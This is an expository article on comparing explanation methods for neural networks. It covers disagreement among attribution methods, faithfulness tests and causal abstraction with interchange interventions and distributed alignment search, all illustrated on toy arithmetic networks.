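# Using formal abstractions to compare explanation methods for neural networks

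## Explanation methods and why their results are hard to compare

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a trained neural network and returns an account of why the network behaves as it does. Dozens of methods exist, and their results take very different forms, such as a coloured map laid over a photograph, a list of internal units, or a short program. This makes it hard to tell whether two explanations of the same network agree, or which is better. One line of research treats every explanation as a claim that a simpler model can stand in for the network, and applies the same tests to all such claims.

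A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, the input, into another, the output. The input may encode the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the entries on a loan application. The network computes the output in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored coefficients, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sums, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The numbers that each layer passes on are its activations. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random ones and adjusting them over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

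Anyone who has a trained network's weights can recompute every activation for any input, or overwrite an activation and see how the output changes. In that sense, as *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out, researchers already have all the low-level causal facts. They lack an account that a person can follow and that is still true of the network. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis for such a system: what it computes, the algorithm it uses, and the machinery that carries out the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues look for explanations at the algorithmic level, which lies between the individual weights and the record of inputs and outputs.

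### What each family of methods returns

Feature-scoring methods, also called attribution methods, score each part of the input by its importance to one output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to compute these scores. Perturbation methods delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes. Gradient methods compute how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the input. Shapley methods average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words, using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings.

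A simple surrogate model imitates the network near one input. The best-known method of this kind, LIME, runs the network on many altered copies of the input and fits a linear model to the results. Users mostly treat the linear model's coefficients as importance scores, so LIME also appears in comparisons of scoring methods.

The other families of methods examine the network's internals. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information, though the network may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, or patterns of activation, using only a few entries at a time. The dictionary is the result, and researchers then try to work out what each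 entry represents. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the explanation, produces a given behaviour. The most ambitious explanations describe a whole algorithm, with named steps and a location in the network for each. Researchers have worked on such explanations of modular arithmetic and integer addition in toy models.

Suppose that a network classifies film reviews, and gives "The film was not good" the label "negative". Six methods might return the following (the details are invented):

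| Family | Result for this review |
|---|---|
| Feature scores | "not" 0.7, "good" 0.2, the other words near 0 |
| Surrogate model | A linear rule that holds for close variants of the sentence, with a large negative coefficient on "not" |
| Probe | A classifier that detects negation from the activations of layer 4, with 95% accuracy |
| Sparse autoencoder | A direction in layer 6 that is active on negated praise |
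| Circuit | Eleven units in layers 3 to 6, with the connections between them |
| Algorithm | Find the opinion word, look up whether it is favourable, reverse the verdict if a negation precedes it |

All six can be true at once. The probe result could also be right and the algorithm wrong, if the network encodes the negation in layer 4 but computes its output some other way. There is also no common scale for comparing a word's score of 0.7 with a set of eleven units. In *XAI Handbook*, Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) traced the difficulty to the word "explanation". They found it defined in the literature as an assignment of causal responsibility, an approximation of a complex model, and a collection of features that contributed to a decision. They argued that researchers who start from different definitions end up working on different problems, so their results can't be compared.

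### Disagreement among feature scores

Feature-scoring methods are hard to compare even though they all return the same kind of object. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement they meant different top features, a different order among those features, or opposite signs. Almost none compared the raw scores, and 24 of the 25 held that scores from different methods are not directly comparable.

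The same study measured the disagreement for six methods on tables, text and images. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, meaning that fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words held the same position in both lists. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, a Shapley method, had a rank correlation of about 0.90 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation) when they scored whole segments of a picture. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral reference input to the actual one, had a correlation of 0.001 with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Those two methods scored single pixels, so some of the difference between the two correlations may come from the size of the units. When the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses either used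 a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or said there was no way to decide.

Disagreement between methods does not show which ones are wrong, so Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, built inputs for which part of the right answer was known in advance. They took an image of random noise and used the network to design two patches for it. One patch raised the output under study. The other raised a different output, and adding or removing it did not change the output under study, so a sound method should give it no credit. Across 1,000 such images, the nine methods tested scored from 0.047 to 1.03, where lower is better. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the output, did best. DeepSHAP did worst. It belongs to a family of methods with mathematical guarantees against this error, but it only approximates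 the quantity to which the guarantees apply. The researchers then designed two patches that could each produce the output alone, so both deserved credit. Extremal Perturbation did worst on this test because it tended to credit only one of them.

Newer measurements give similar results. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two language models, BERT and the more recent ModernBERT, on strings of punctuation and common words with random labels, so no word or position carried any information about the label. The six scoring methods they applied were still systematically biased. On ModernBERT, the plain gradient heavily favoured the start of the text, while Integrated Gradients was more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas. For a model of brain scans, *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort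 Adaptation* (2026) reports that Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input gave closely matching rankings. The plain gradient had little or no correlation with either, and in one case a correlation of −0.35 with Integrated Gradients. Methods that score training examples instead of input features show a similar divide. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares twelve of them and finds that agreement is high within each family, but that no family is a reliable proxy for another.

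A linear pricing model shows why the plain gradient and its multiplied version give different results. Suppose the model prices a flat at 2,000 euros per square metre plus 10,000 euros per bathroom, and the flat has 80 square metres and one bathroom. The plain gradient ranks the bathroom first, because one more bathroom adds more to the price than one more square metre. Multiplying each gradient by its input puts floor area first, with 160,000 euros against 10,000. Both rankings are correct, but the first is based on how fast the price changes with each feature, and the second on how much of the price each feature accounts for. On a linear model like this one, Integrated Gradients measured from a reference of zero gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input, which helps explain why those two methods are repeatedly grouped together. Krishna and colleagues had found the same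 grouping in 2022, on data about criminal defendants.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in how the methods measure an effect, and much less to differences in quality. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace scoring methods back to a handful of choices, including what it means for a feature to be absent and which reference input to compare against. They ask authors to report these choices along with the scores, and they consider it usually ill-posed to ask which method is correct. That seems right for the flat, but a method may be in error if it gives credit to a patch that has no influence on the output, or prefers full stops where punctuation carries no information. A table of pairwise correlations cannot separate such errors from harmless differences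 of definition. The scheme is also limited to scores, and Sarpong and Commey largely leave aside circuits and other mechanistic explanations.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the network computes, and plausible to the extent that people find it coherent and convincing. Sun adds a third criterion, utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone reach a goal such as making a better decision. Sun also warns that a readable and persuasive explanation may still misdescribe how the model reached its output.

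An explanation can easily have one of the two properties without the other. A common check on image explanations is whether the highlighted area matches the object that a person outlined. This measures plausibility because, as Khakzar and colleagues object, the network may not rely on the features a person would use. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, its explanation should highlight the water, but that explanation would fail the check.

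A more drastic demonstration uses networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently significant brain activity using the standard analysis. The paper's machine learning counterpart is a language model with random weights. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe could predict from its activations, better than chance, whether a review was favourable. The probe worked because a random network still passes along a good deal of information about its input, so its success doesn't show that the network had learned to detect sentiment. The paper collects similar findings for feature scores, sparse autoencoders and circuits, all of which can yield sensible-looking results on random networks.

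Faithfulness is therefore the property to test, but the existing tests don't always give consistent results. A typical test removes the words that a method ranked highest and records how far the prediction falls. *DocXEval* (2026) compares several faithfulness measures for models that read documents. Five of the measures rank explanation methods in much the same order, while two others show no correlation with the rest. Most such tests also require a list of scored inputs. If an explanation is instead a dictionary of directions or a three-step algorithm, researchers must decide what it implies about removing a word before they can apply the word-removal test.

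### Explanations as stand-ins for the network

Geiger and colleagues propose writing down what each explanation implies about the network's behaviour as a small model, with a few variables and rules that connect them. The explanation then amounts to a claim that this high-level model can stand in for the network, both on ordinary inputs and under interventions, in which an experimenter sets part of the network to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. They call the relation between this model and the network causal abstraction, and offer it as a common language for comparing methods and for ruling out "just-so" stories with no basis in the network's internals. They restate circuits, sparse autoencoders, LIME, Integrated Gradients and many other methods in these terms.

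The film-review algorithm illustrates how such a claim can be tested. One step checks for a negation, and the explanation specifies which activations carry the result. An experimenter can run the network on "The film was good", copy those activations, and insert them while the network processes "The film was not good". If the explanation is right, the verdict should turn positive. If it stays negative, the explanation is wrong about this network, even if the algorithm looks sensible. The claim behind a circuit is different, for instance that disabling everything outside the eleven units leaves the verdict unchanged, but it is also tested by intervening on the network and comparing its behavior with what the explanation predicts.

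*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reaches a similar view through statistics. It treats an explanation as a surrogate used to answer a chosen set of questions about the network, and describes every method by three choices: the questions, the permitted forms of surrogate, and the measure of error. Stating these choices makes many apparent conflicts between methods easier to diagnose. Methods that answer different questions, like the two rankings for the flat, do not contradict each other, but if two methods give incompatible answers to the same question, at least one is wrong.

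The approach cannot show whether people find an explanation clear or useful, which has to be tested in user studies. It also carries a risk, because the same paper lists causal abstraction among the methods that can produce explanations of random networks. Whether a common test separates true explanations from false ones depends on what it requires of the high-level model and of the link between that model and the network.

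## When a simple model counts as an abstraction of a network

A small arithmetic task is enough to state the requirements exactly. A network receives three digits, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. The proposed explanation is that the network first computes S = x + y and then adds z. The task and the explanation come from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021). The three toy networks below each have a single layer of two units between input and output.

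| Network | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x + y | z | sum of the two units |
| B | x | y + z | sum of the two units |
| C | a = S + 2z | b = S − z | (2a + b)/3 |

All three give the right answer on all 1,000 possible inputs (in C, the output equals S + z), so comparing inputs and outputs cannot show which of them the explanation fits.

### Causal models and interventions

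*Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism for each, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. The high-level model here has the variables x, y, z, S and the output O. Its mechanisms are S = x + y and O = S + z, and the experimenter supplies x, y and z. One variable is a direct cause of another if changing it alone can change the other's value. By these mechanisms, S depends on x and y but not on z. As long as no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, each input determines the value of every variable. For the input (1, 2, 3), the model gives S = 3 and O = 6.

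A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are the inputs, units and outputs, and its mechanisms are the computations in its layers.

A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of some variables with constants and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Forcing S to 9 on the input (1, 2, 3) gives O = 9 + 3 = 12, while x and y stay at 1 and 2, although they no longer add up to S. This separates the effect of S from the variables that normally determine it. Hard interventions are easy to reason about because their order makes no difference if they target different variables, and the later one overrides the earlier if they target the same variable.

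### The alignment map and the condition it must meet

An explanation of a network also has to specify where in the network each high-level variable is represented. The alignment map does this in two parts. The first part assigns each high-level variable a non-empty set of network variables. These sets must not overlap, and any remaining network variables are unmapped. The second part is a value map for each high-level variable, which translates the activations in its set into a value of that variable.

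For network A, the obvious alignment assigns the first unit to S, and the value map takes an activation of 9 to S = 9. The inputs and the output correspond one to one. The second unit, a copy of z, stays unmapped because the high-level model takes z straight from the input. A value map may leave some activations untranslated, such as 4.7, which is not the sum of two digits.

Together, the value maps translate a complete state of the network into a complete state of the high-level model. This translation is usually called τ. The maps also translate interventions, through a translation called ω, so forcing the first unit to 9 becomes forcing S to 9. But ω covers only interventions that fix every member of an assigned set. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows why with an election model. If the high-level model groups 99 voters into three blocs and records only each bloc's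 total, forcing one voter's choice has no clear counterpart in it.

The central condition is that, for every network intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(state of the network under i) = state of the high-level model under ω(i).

There are two ways to get from an intervention on the network to a state of the high-level model, and both must give the same state. Suppose network A receives the input (1, 2, 3) and its first unit is forced to 9. The first way is to run the network, which outputs 12, and then translate its state into S = 9 and O = 12. The second is to translate the intervention first, which forces S to 9, and then run the high-level model, which also gives O = 12.

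If the two routes agree for every translatable intervention, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network under that alignment. A single mismatch rules out that alignment, but another alignment between the same two models may still meet the condition.

### Where the definition comes from

The condition predates its use on neural networks. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) asked when two causal models describe the same system at different levels of detail, as when a physicist replaces the motions of gas molecules with temperature and pressure. They gave total cholesterol as an example of a bad simplification. Experiments on how it affects heart disease contradicted each other, because a diet can raise the total by raising LDL, which is thought to be harmful, or HDL, which is thought to be protective. Raising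 total cholesterol therefore has no single effect on heart disease, so a model that contains only the total cannot be consistent with one that contains LDL and HDL separately.

Rubenstein and colleagues called a consistent pair of models an exact transformation. Their models involve chance, so the two routes must give the same probability distribution. The map between interventions must cover every intervention that the high-level model allows. It must also preserve order, so if one intervention extends another, its translation must extend the other's.

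Beckers and Halpern showed that this definition is too permissive. In one of their examples, X₂ copies X₁ in the first model, and the two variables are unrelated in the second. The first model allows only interventions on X₁, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. Each model then counts as an exact transformation of the other, although only one of them contains a causal link. This happens because the definition lets the modeller pair "set X₁ to 0" with "set both to 0", even when the map between states leaves every state unchanged.

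Beckers and Halpern closed this loophole by deriving the map between interventions from the map between states. They also required every state of the high-level model to correspond to at least one low-level state. A strong abstraction must also represent every possible high-level intervention, and a constructive abstraction must build each high-level variable from its own cluster of low-level variables. They expected constructive abstractions to be the most useful in practice, and conjectured that strong abstractions are constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions.

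*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) has since given examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, so requiring separate clusters rules out some strong abstractions. Constructive abstraction is still the standard notion. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as central, perhaps paradigmatic, and particularly useful for AI models.

### Dropping variables, merging variables and merging values

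Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* that any alignment of this kind breaks down into three operations. They illustrate the operations with a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its first hidden unit holds x₁ − x₂, or 0 if that is negative. The second holds x₂ − x₁, or 0 if that is negative, and the third holds x₁ + x₂. The output is half the sum of the three units. For the inputs 7 and 4, the units hold 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7.

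The first operation drops variables, which statisticians call marginalisation. Once the third unit is dropped, the output depends directly on that unit's inputs and equals half the sum of x₁, x₂ and the two remaining units. The second operation merges variables, combining the two remaining units into one variable whose value is a pair of numbers, such as (3, 0). The third operation merges values, replacing each pair with "yes" if x₁ is at least as large as x₂ and "no" otherwise. The result is a simple algorithm that finds which number is larger and returns it.

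The output is the same at every stage, but the final model no longer records how far apart the two numbers are. Whether that is a loss depends on what the explanation is for. Network A takes less work, since we only need to drop the second unit and restrict the first to the whole numbers from 0 to 18.

### Interchange interventions

The value map for network A is obvious only because the table above lists what each unit computes. A trained network has no such table, so nobody knows in advance which activation stands for S = 9. Setting an activation to an arbitrary number may put the network into a state that no input would produce.

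An interchange intervention, such as the earlier test on the film reviews, avoids both problems. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the activations of the units assigned to a variable with the ones they have on another input, the source. The source also determines the value map. For example, the assigned unit's activation on the input (5, 4, 6) must represent S = 9, because 5 + 4 = 9. The experimenter then makes the same replacement in the high-level model, whose output is the prediction for the network's output.

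With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (5, 4, 6), S takes the value 9 from the source, z keeps the value 3 from the base, and the high-level model predicts 12. Patching a unit means replacing its value with its value on the source. Patching the first unit of network A gives 9 + 3 = 12. In network B, patching the first unit changes it from 1 to 5 and gives 5 + 5 = 10. Patching the second changes it from 5 to 10 and gives 1 + 10 = 11. Patching both gives 15, which is the answer for the source.

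No choice of units, or of directions across them, would make the explanation of B correct. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) both give B's hidden layer activations of 1 and 5, but S is 3 for the first input and 4 for the second. S therefore can't be recovered from the layer, so no value map can exist, however complicated. A different high-level model, which computes y + z and then adds x, does abstract B.

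In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues first write a hypothesis as a causal model, then search for an alignment with the network, and finally test it with interchange interventions. Their high-level model also has a variable for the stored copy of z. If the network's output matches the model's prediction for every pair of base and source inputs, for both S and this copy, then the model is a constructive abstraction of the network, because no other interventions on the model remain to test.

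A computer can run every case for a small system. The worked example in *Causal Abstraction* is a hand-built network that takes two pairs of shapes and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. With three possible shapes in each of four positions, there are 81 inputs. These give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two sources, and the intended algorithm passes every test.

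### Approximate abstraction and IIA

Networks trained on real data will rarely meet the condition exactly. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) argue in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* that the same is true of most scientific models. They measure the distance between the results of the two routes and take the largest distance over all allowed interventions and background conditions. If this largest distance is at most α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction to within α. Setting α to zero restores the exact definition.

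They also offer versions that take averages, because the worst case may be unrealistic. In principle, someone could bring a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A heater with a fan will almost never do that, so an average can give that case appropriately little weight.

The definition in *Causal Abstraction* leaves three choices open: how to score the similarity of two high-level states, what probability to give each intervention, and how to combine the scores into one number. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is one way of making these choices. Each interchange intervention scores 1 if the network's output matches the simple model's prediction and 0 if it does not, and IIA is the average score, which is the share of interventions where the two match. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is the same as ordinary accuracy.

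Geiger and colleagues credit the measure to an earlier paper, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which also used interchange interventions to train networks to match a chosen causal model. If the training loss reaches zero, the causal model is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network.

For the toy networks, IIA can be computed over all one million pairs of base and source inputs. The first unit of network A scores 100%. The first unit of network B scores 10%, because patching it gives the predicted output only when base and source have the same y. IIA does not account for states between the patched units and the output, so a high score alone does not establish an abstraction.

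### Variables that sit in directions

Network C looks as bad as network B at first. The base (1, 2, 3) gives a = 9 and b = 0, and the source (5, 4, 6) gives a = 21 and b = 3. Patching a gives (42 + 0)/3 = 14 and patching b gives (18 + 3)/3 = 7, so neither patch gives 12.

Unlike B, however, C lets us recover both variables from its two units, as S = (a + 2b)/3 and z = (a − b)/3. Each unit carries a mixture of S and z, and the two mixtures differ enough to be separated. Researchers call such units polysemantic and have long known that they are common in neural networks.

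It helps to picture the hidden layer as a plane, with a on one axis and b on the other. Each state of the layer is a point in the plane. S and z give a second pair of coordinates for the same points, on tilted axes, just as a map can have a grid that doesn't run north to south. Changing from one grid to the other is a change of basis, and it suggests a way to patch S alone:

1. Convert both states to the new coordinates. The base (9, 0) becomes S = 3, z = 3, and the source (21, 3) becomes S = 9, z = 6.
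2. Replace S in the base with its source value and keep z, which gives S = 9, z = 3.
3. Convert back to the original units, which gives a = 9 + 6 = 15 and b = 9 − 3 = 6.
4. Let the network finish. The output is (30 + 6)/3 = 12, as predicted.

In the new coordinates, network C is the same as network A. It has one variable for S and one for z, and it adds them. *Causal Abstraction* calls such a rewriting a bijective translation, meaning that it can be reversed without losing information. The high-level model is then a constructive abstraction of the rewritten network, in the sense defined above.

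The intervention on S adds 6 to both a and b, and the 6 depends on the state the network was already in. It is therefore not a hard intervention on the original units, which would fix each at a constant. Earlier versions of the theory covered only interventions that replace a mechanism, so Geiger and colleagues extended it to ones that modify the existing mechanism. They impose algebraic conditions that keep these operations well behaved. In C, an experimenter can set S and z in either order with the same result, and a second setting of S overrides the first. Hard interventions are easy to reason about because they have these same two properties.

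### How distributed alignment search works

In a trained network with hundreds of units per layer, nobody can find the right coordinates by inspection. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for finding them called distributed alignment search (DAS). Earlier work tested sets of units one after another, whereas DAS searches for directions using gradient descent, the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains the network.

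The researcher chooses a high-level model, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions each variable may occupy. DAS starts from an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations. For a batch of base and source inputs, it rotates the activations, exchanges the coordinates assigned to a variable, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the high-level model's prediction and adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed, so DAS learns only the alignment.

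The paper's introductory example is a two-unit network that outputs "true" only if both its inputs are true. It encodes true as 1 and false as 0, rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, adds the resulting activations and subtracts 1.8. A positive result means "true". If the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true), giving the first input its source value should make the answer "true", but patching the first unit gives about −0.26, which means "false". Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees puts each input in its own coordinate. Replacing the first coordinate with its source value then gives about 0.08, or "true", so the first patch failed because of the choice of coordinates.

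DAS found similar structure in trained networks. On the task with two pairs of objects, its best alignment reached an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that first checks each pair. The best alignment from a search over groups of units reached 60%. These scores come from the same data used to fit the DAS rotation. For a BERT model that judges whether one sentence implies another, DAS also reached 100%, with one variable for negation and one for the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal".

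A second rotation split the apparent representation of that relation almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. Similarly, if a layer in a toy network stores x and y in separate units, patching the two units together transfers their sum S perfectly, even though the network has not yet added them. Merging variables and merging values allow S to be aligned with both units, so a perfect score does not show that the network has computed the variable at that layer. On the task with pairs of objects, the same check found no such split, which suggests that the network does compute whether a pair matches.

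Researchers have to choose the number of dimensions per variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied the approach to the language model Alpaca, introduced a variant called Boundless DAS that learns this number along with the rotation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, saves computation by learning only the directions assigned to the variable instead of a complete rotation.

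Rotations are restricted because they keep the axes at right angles. In network C, S varies along the direction (1, 2), so the natural attempt is to exchange that coordinate and keep the perpendicular one fixed. But the perpendicular coordinate is proportional to 2a − b, which equals S + 5z. Keeping it fixed while S rises from 3 to 9 lowers z from 3 to 1.8, so the output is 10.8 instead of 12. In general, this exchange changes the output by only four fifths of the change in S. No other rotation solves the problem, because exchanging any other single direction would bring some of the source's z into the result.

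Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) ran into failures of rotation in real networks, which they describe in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained small networks to see a number of symbols and then produce the same number of response symbols. The hypothesis was a program with one variable for the running count and another for the phase of the task. Seemingly minor changes to the task had large effects on how well rotations could align the network with the program. They therefore allowed any invertible linear map Q in place of a rotation:

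new state = Q⁻¹[(1 − D)Q(base) + D·Q(source)]

Here D is a mask that selects the coordinates to exchange. For network C, Q converts (a, b) to (S, z), D selects S, and the formula reproduces the four steps above. The DAS paper's original definition of the exchange already allowed any invertible function, but its experiments used rotations because they are easier to optimise. Researchers disagree about how much freedom the map should have, since a flexible enough map can make almost any explanation fit.

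The table gives the results for every patch discussed here. IIA and the largest error cover all one million pairs of inputs.

| What takes its source value | Output in the example (12 predicted) | IIA | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: first unit, x + y | 12 | 100% | 0 |
| B: first unit, x | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| B: second unit, y + z | 11 | 6.7% | 18 |
| C: unit a | 14 | 2.2% | 18 |
| C: unit b | 7 | 3.2% | 15 |
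| C: direction (1, 2), perpendicular direction fixed | 10.8 | 6.7% | 3.6 |
| C: (a + 2b)/3, z fixed | 12 | 100% | 0 |

The rotated direction in C and the second unit of B have the same IIA, because each gives exactly the right output in 6.7% of cases. But the largest error is 3.6 for the direction in C and 18 for the unit in B, so the direction in C is a much better approximation by the worst-case measure of Beckers and colleagues. For C, a linear map can also remove the error entirely.

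## Explanation methods rewritten as claims about abstractions

DAS starts from a high-level model that the researcher has written down. Most other explanation methods do not, so someone has to supply a model before the condition for an abstraction can apply to their results. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues do this for more than a dozen methods. They work out which variables the high-level model contains (the method does not test anything the model omits), which interventions on the network count as tests of the model, and how to score a mismatch.

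### Models with only an input and an output

The smallest of these high-level models has two variables, the input and the output, with an arrow from the input to the output. The network's units in between are not mapped to any variable, and the experimenter intervenes only by changing the input.

Geiger and colleagues define LIME's fidelity as the average distance between the surrogate's outputs and the network's, over a finite set of inputs close to the one under study. This is a case of approximate abstraction, which leaves three choices open. Here, similarity is the distance between outputs, every input in the set has the same probability, and the final score is the mean. The surrogate may have internal steps, as a decision tree does, but fidelity does not depend on whether these match the network's steps. LIME's inventors see this as a benefit because it lets the method work on any model.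 Ignoring internal steps also means that two networks with the same behaviour get the same explanation. For example, the surrogate x + y + z perfectly fits each of the toy networks A, B and C in every neighbourhood.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues interpret Integrated Gradients causally. Each gradient on the line from the reference to the input is the effect of raising a feature by a tiny amount. A feature's score is the average of these effects, multiplied by the feature's distance from its reference value. In all three toy networks, the gradient for every digit is 1, so with a reference of zero, the input (1, 2, 3) gets scores of 1, 2 and 3 in each network.

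Researchers can score hidden units in the same way. For this input, both units of network A hold the value 3 and have equal weight in the output, so each scores 3, although one adds two digits and the other copies the third digit. The 2021 paper has a similar example with four digits, where two units both score 7. It presents this as a limit on what a single number can express, not as a flaw in the method.

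The scores of a layer's units always add up to the actual output minus the output at the reference values. The scores can therefore also be used to calculate the effect of a patch. If a unit's reference value is its activation on a source input, subtracting its score from the actual output gives the patched output. For the first unit of A, whose activation is 3 on the base input and 9 on the source input, the score is −6 and the patched output is 6 − (−6) = 12. Geiger and colleagues note that computing an integral is an inefficient way to get this number.

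A local score may reveal little even about a model's behaviour at other inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers what a function's value and gradient at one point reveal about its values elsewhere. If the function can be any polynomial, they reveal nothing about the labels at other points, because for any labels on a finite set of those points, some polynomial matches both the labels and the gradient. If the gradients are bounded and change smoothly, the gradient at one point does limit what the labels elsewhere can be.

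Concept-effect methods also use a two-variable chain, but its first variable is outside the network. CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews, tests how well a method estimates the effect of food quality on the star rating that a classifier predicts. The full causal model contains the diner's experience (food, service, noise and ambiance), the text of the review and all the classifier's units. The abstraction keeps only food quality and the predicted rating, with a single arrow from one to the other. It doesn't show which words in the review produce the effect or how the classifier processes them.

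### Mediators and paths

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of the effect of changing the input passes through a chosen set of units between the input and the output, called the mediator. The total effect is the whole change in the output. To find the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the old input but gives the mediator the value it would have under the new input. To find the direct effect, the experimenter uses the new input and holds the mediator at its old value.

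On the input (1, 2, 3), raising y from 2 to 4 adds 2 to the output of every toy network. In A, the first unit carries the whole effect. In B, the second unit carries it, because y reaches the output only through that unit. In C, unit a carries 4/3 and unit b carries 2/3. The contributions can also have opposite signs. Raising z from 3 to 6 adds 3 to C's output, of which a contributes 4 and b contributes −1.

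Mediation is complete if the indirect effect always equals the total effect, in which case the high-level model has no arrow that bypasses the middle variable. Every path in A, B and C runs through the hidden layer, so the layer as a whole is a complete mediator in all three, and a mediation analysis of the whole layer cannot distinguish them. An analysis of single units can distinguish them, but it measures only the size of a unit's effect, not what the unit represents.

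Path patching narrows the experiment to a connection between two units, a sender and a receiver. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give the sender its value from the source input, and hold any units that should not respond at their base values.
2. Record the value that the receiver computes under these conditions.
3. Run the network on the base input again, changing only the receiver, to the recorded value.

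Geiger and colleagues call this a recursive interchange intervention, because the inserted value comes from a run in which the experimenter had already intervened. In the toy networks, patching the path from y to the first unit gives the same numbers as mediation. The two methods give different results in deeper networks, where a sender can influence the output through many paths.

### Switching parts off

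Ablation disrupts part of a network to learn what it does, much as neuroscientists learn about a brain region by observing what a patient can no longer do after damage to it. The experimenter replaces some activations with zeros, their average over many inputs, or values from an unrelated input, or adds random noise to them. In the matching high-level model, the output is caused by both the input and a variable that records whether the ablation has taken place, which makes the output a collider (a variable with two arrows pointing into it).

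The replacement value can determine whether a unit appears to affect the output. On the input (1, 2, 3), unit b of network C is already 0, so setting it to zero leaves the output at 6. Replacing it with 4.5, its average over all 1,000 inputs, changes the output to 7.5.

Concept erasure is an ablation that removes information about one concept from a layer. The researcher specifies in advance how this should degrade the network's behaviour. For example, after "dog" is erased, a captioning model should misdescribe pictures of dogs but handle all other pictures as before. The high-level model has a binary variable for whether the concept is present, but no variable for the concept's values. A successful experiment is therefore evidence that the network uses the concept, but it doesn't show how the network uses it.

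For a circuit, the switch cuts every connection outside the circuit, and the explanation holds if the behaviour under study remains. The claim that these networks first compute S = x + y suggests a circuit in which x and y feed the first unit and z feeds the second. When all other input connections are set to zero and the input is (1, 2, 3), network A still outputs 6, but B outputs 4 and C outputs 1. C fails even though its hidden layer contains both S and z, because this circuit is made of whole units and C mixes the two variables in each unit. The test covers only the chosen behaviour, so it does not examine the steps within the circuit or rule out a smaller circuit that works as well. Causal scrubbing, which Geiger and colleagues place in the same group, starts from a detailed high-level model but uses it only to choose replacement inputs and never intervenes on it.

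A weakness of these translations is that the high-level model's output mechanism is a copy of the network's input–output function when the switch is off. The model may satisfy the condition for an abstraction, but it is not a simple account of the network, and only its behavior when the switch is on has explanatory content.

### Changing the coordinates

Principal component analysis (PCA), sparse autoencoders, probes and DAS all give new coordinates for a layer, as in the step that separated S from z in network C. They differ in how they choose the coordinates.

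PCA picks the directions along which the activations vary most. On network C, it just returns the two original units, because a and b are uncorrelated over the 1,000 inputs. A sparse autoencoder would count as a bijective translation if it reconstructed the activations perfectly. In practice it never does, so Geiger and colleagues describe the result as an approximate transformation of the network.

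Neither method comes with a high-level model, so researchers have to match the directions with variables afterwards. One way is differential binary masking, which uses interventions to learn which directions to assign to a variable. Until the directions are matched with variables, a dictionary of directions implies no prediction that patching could refute.

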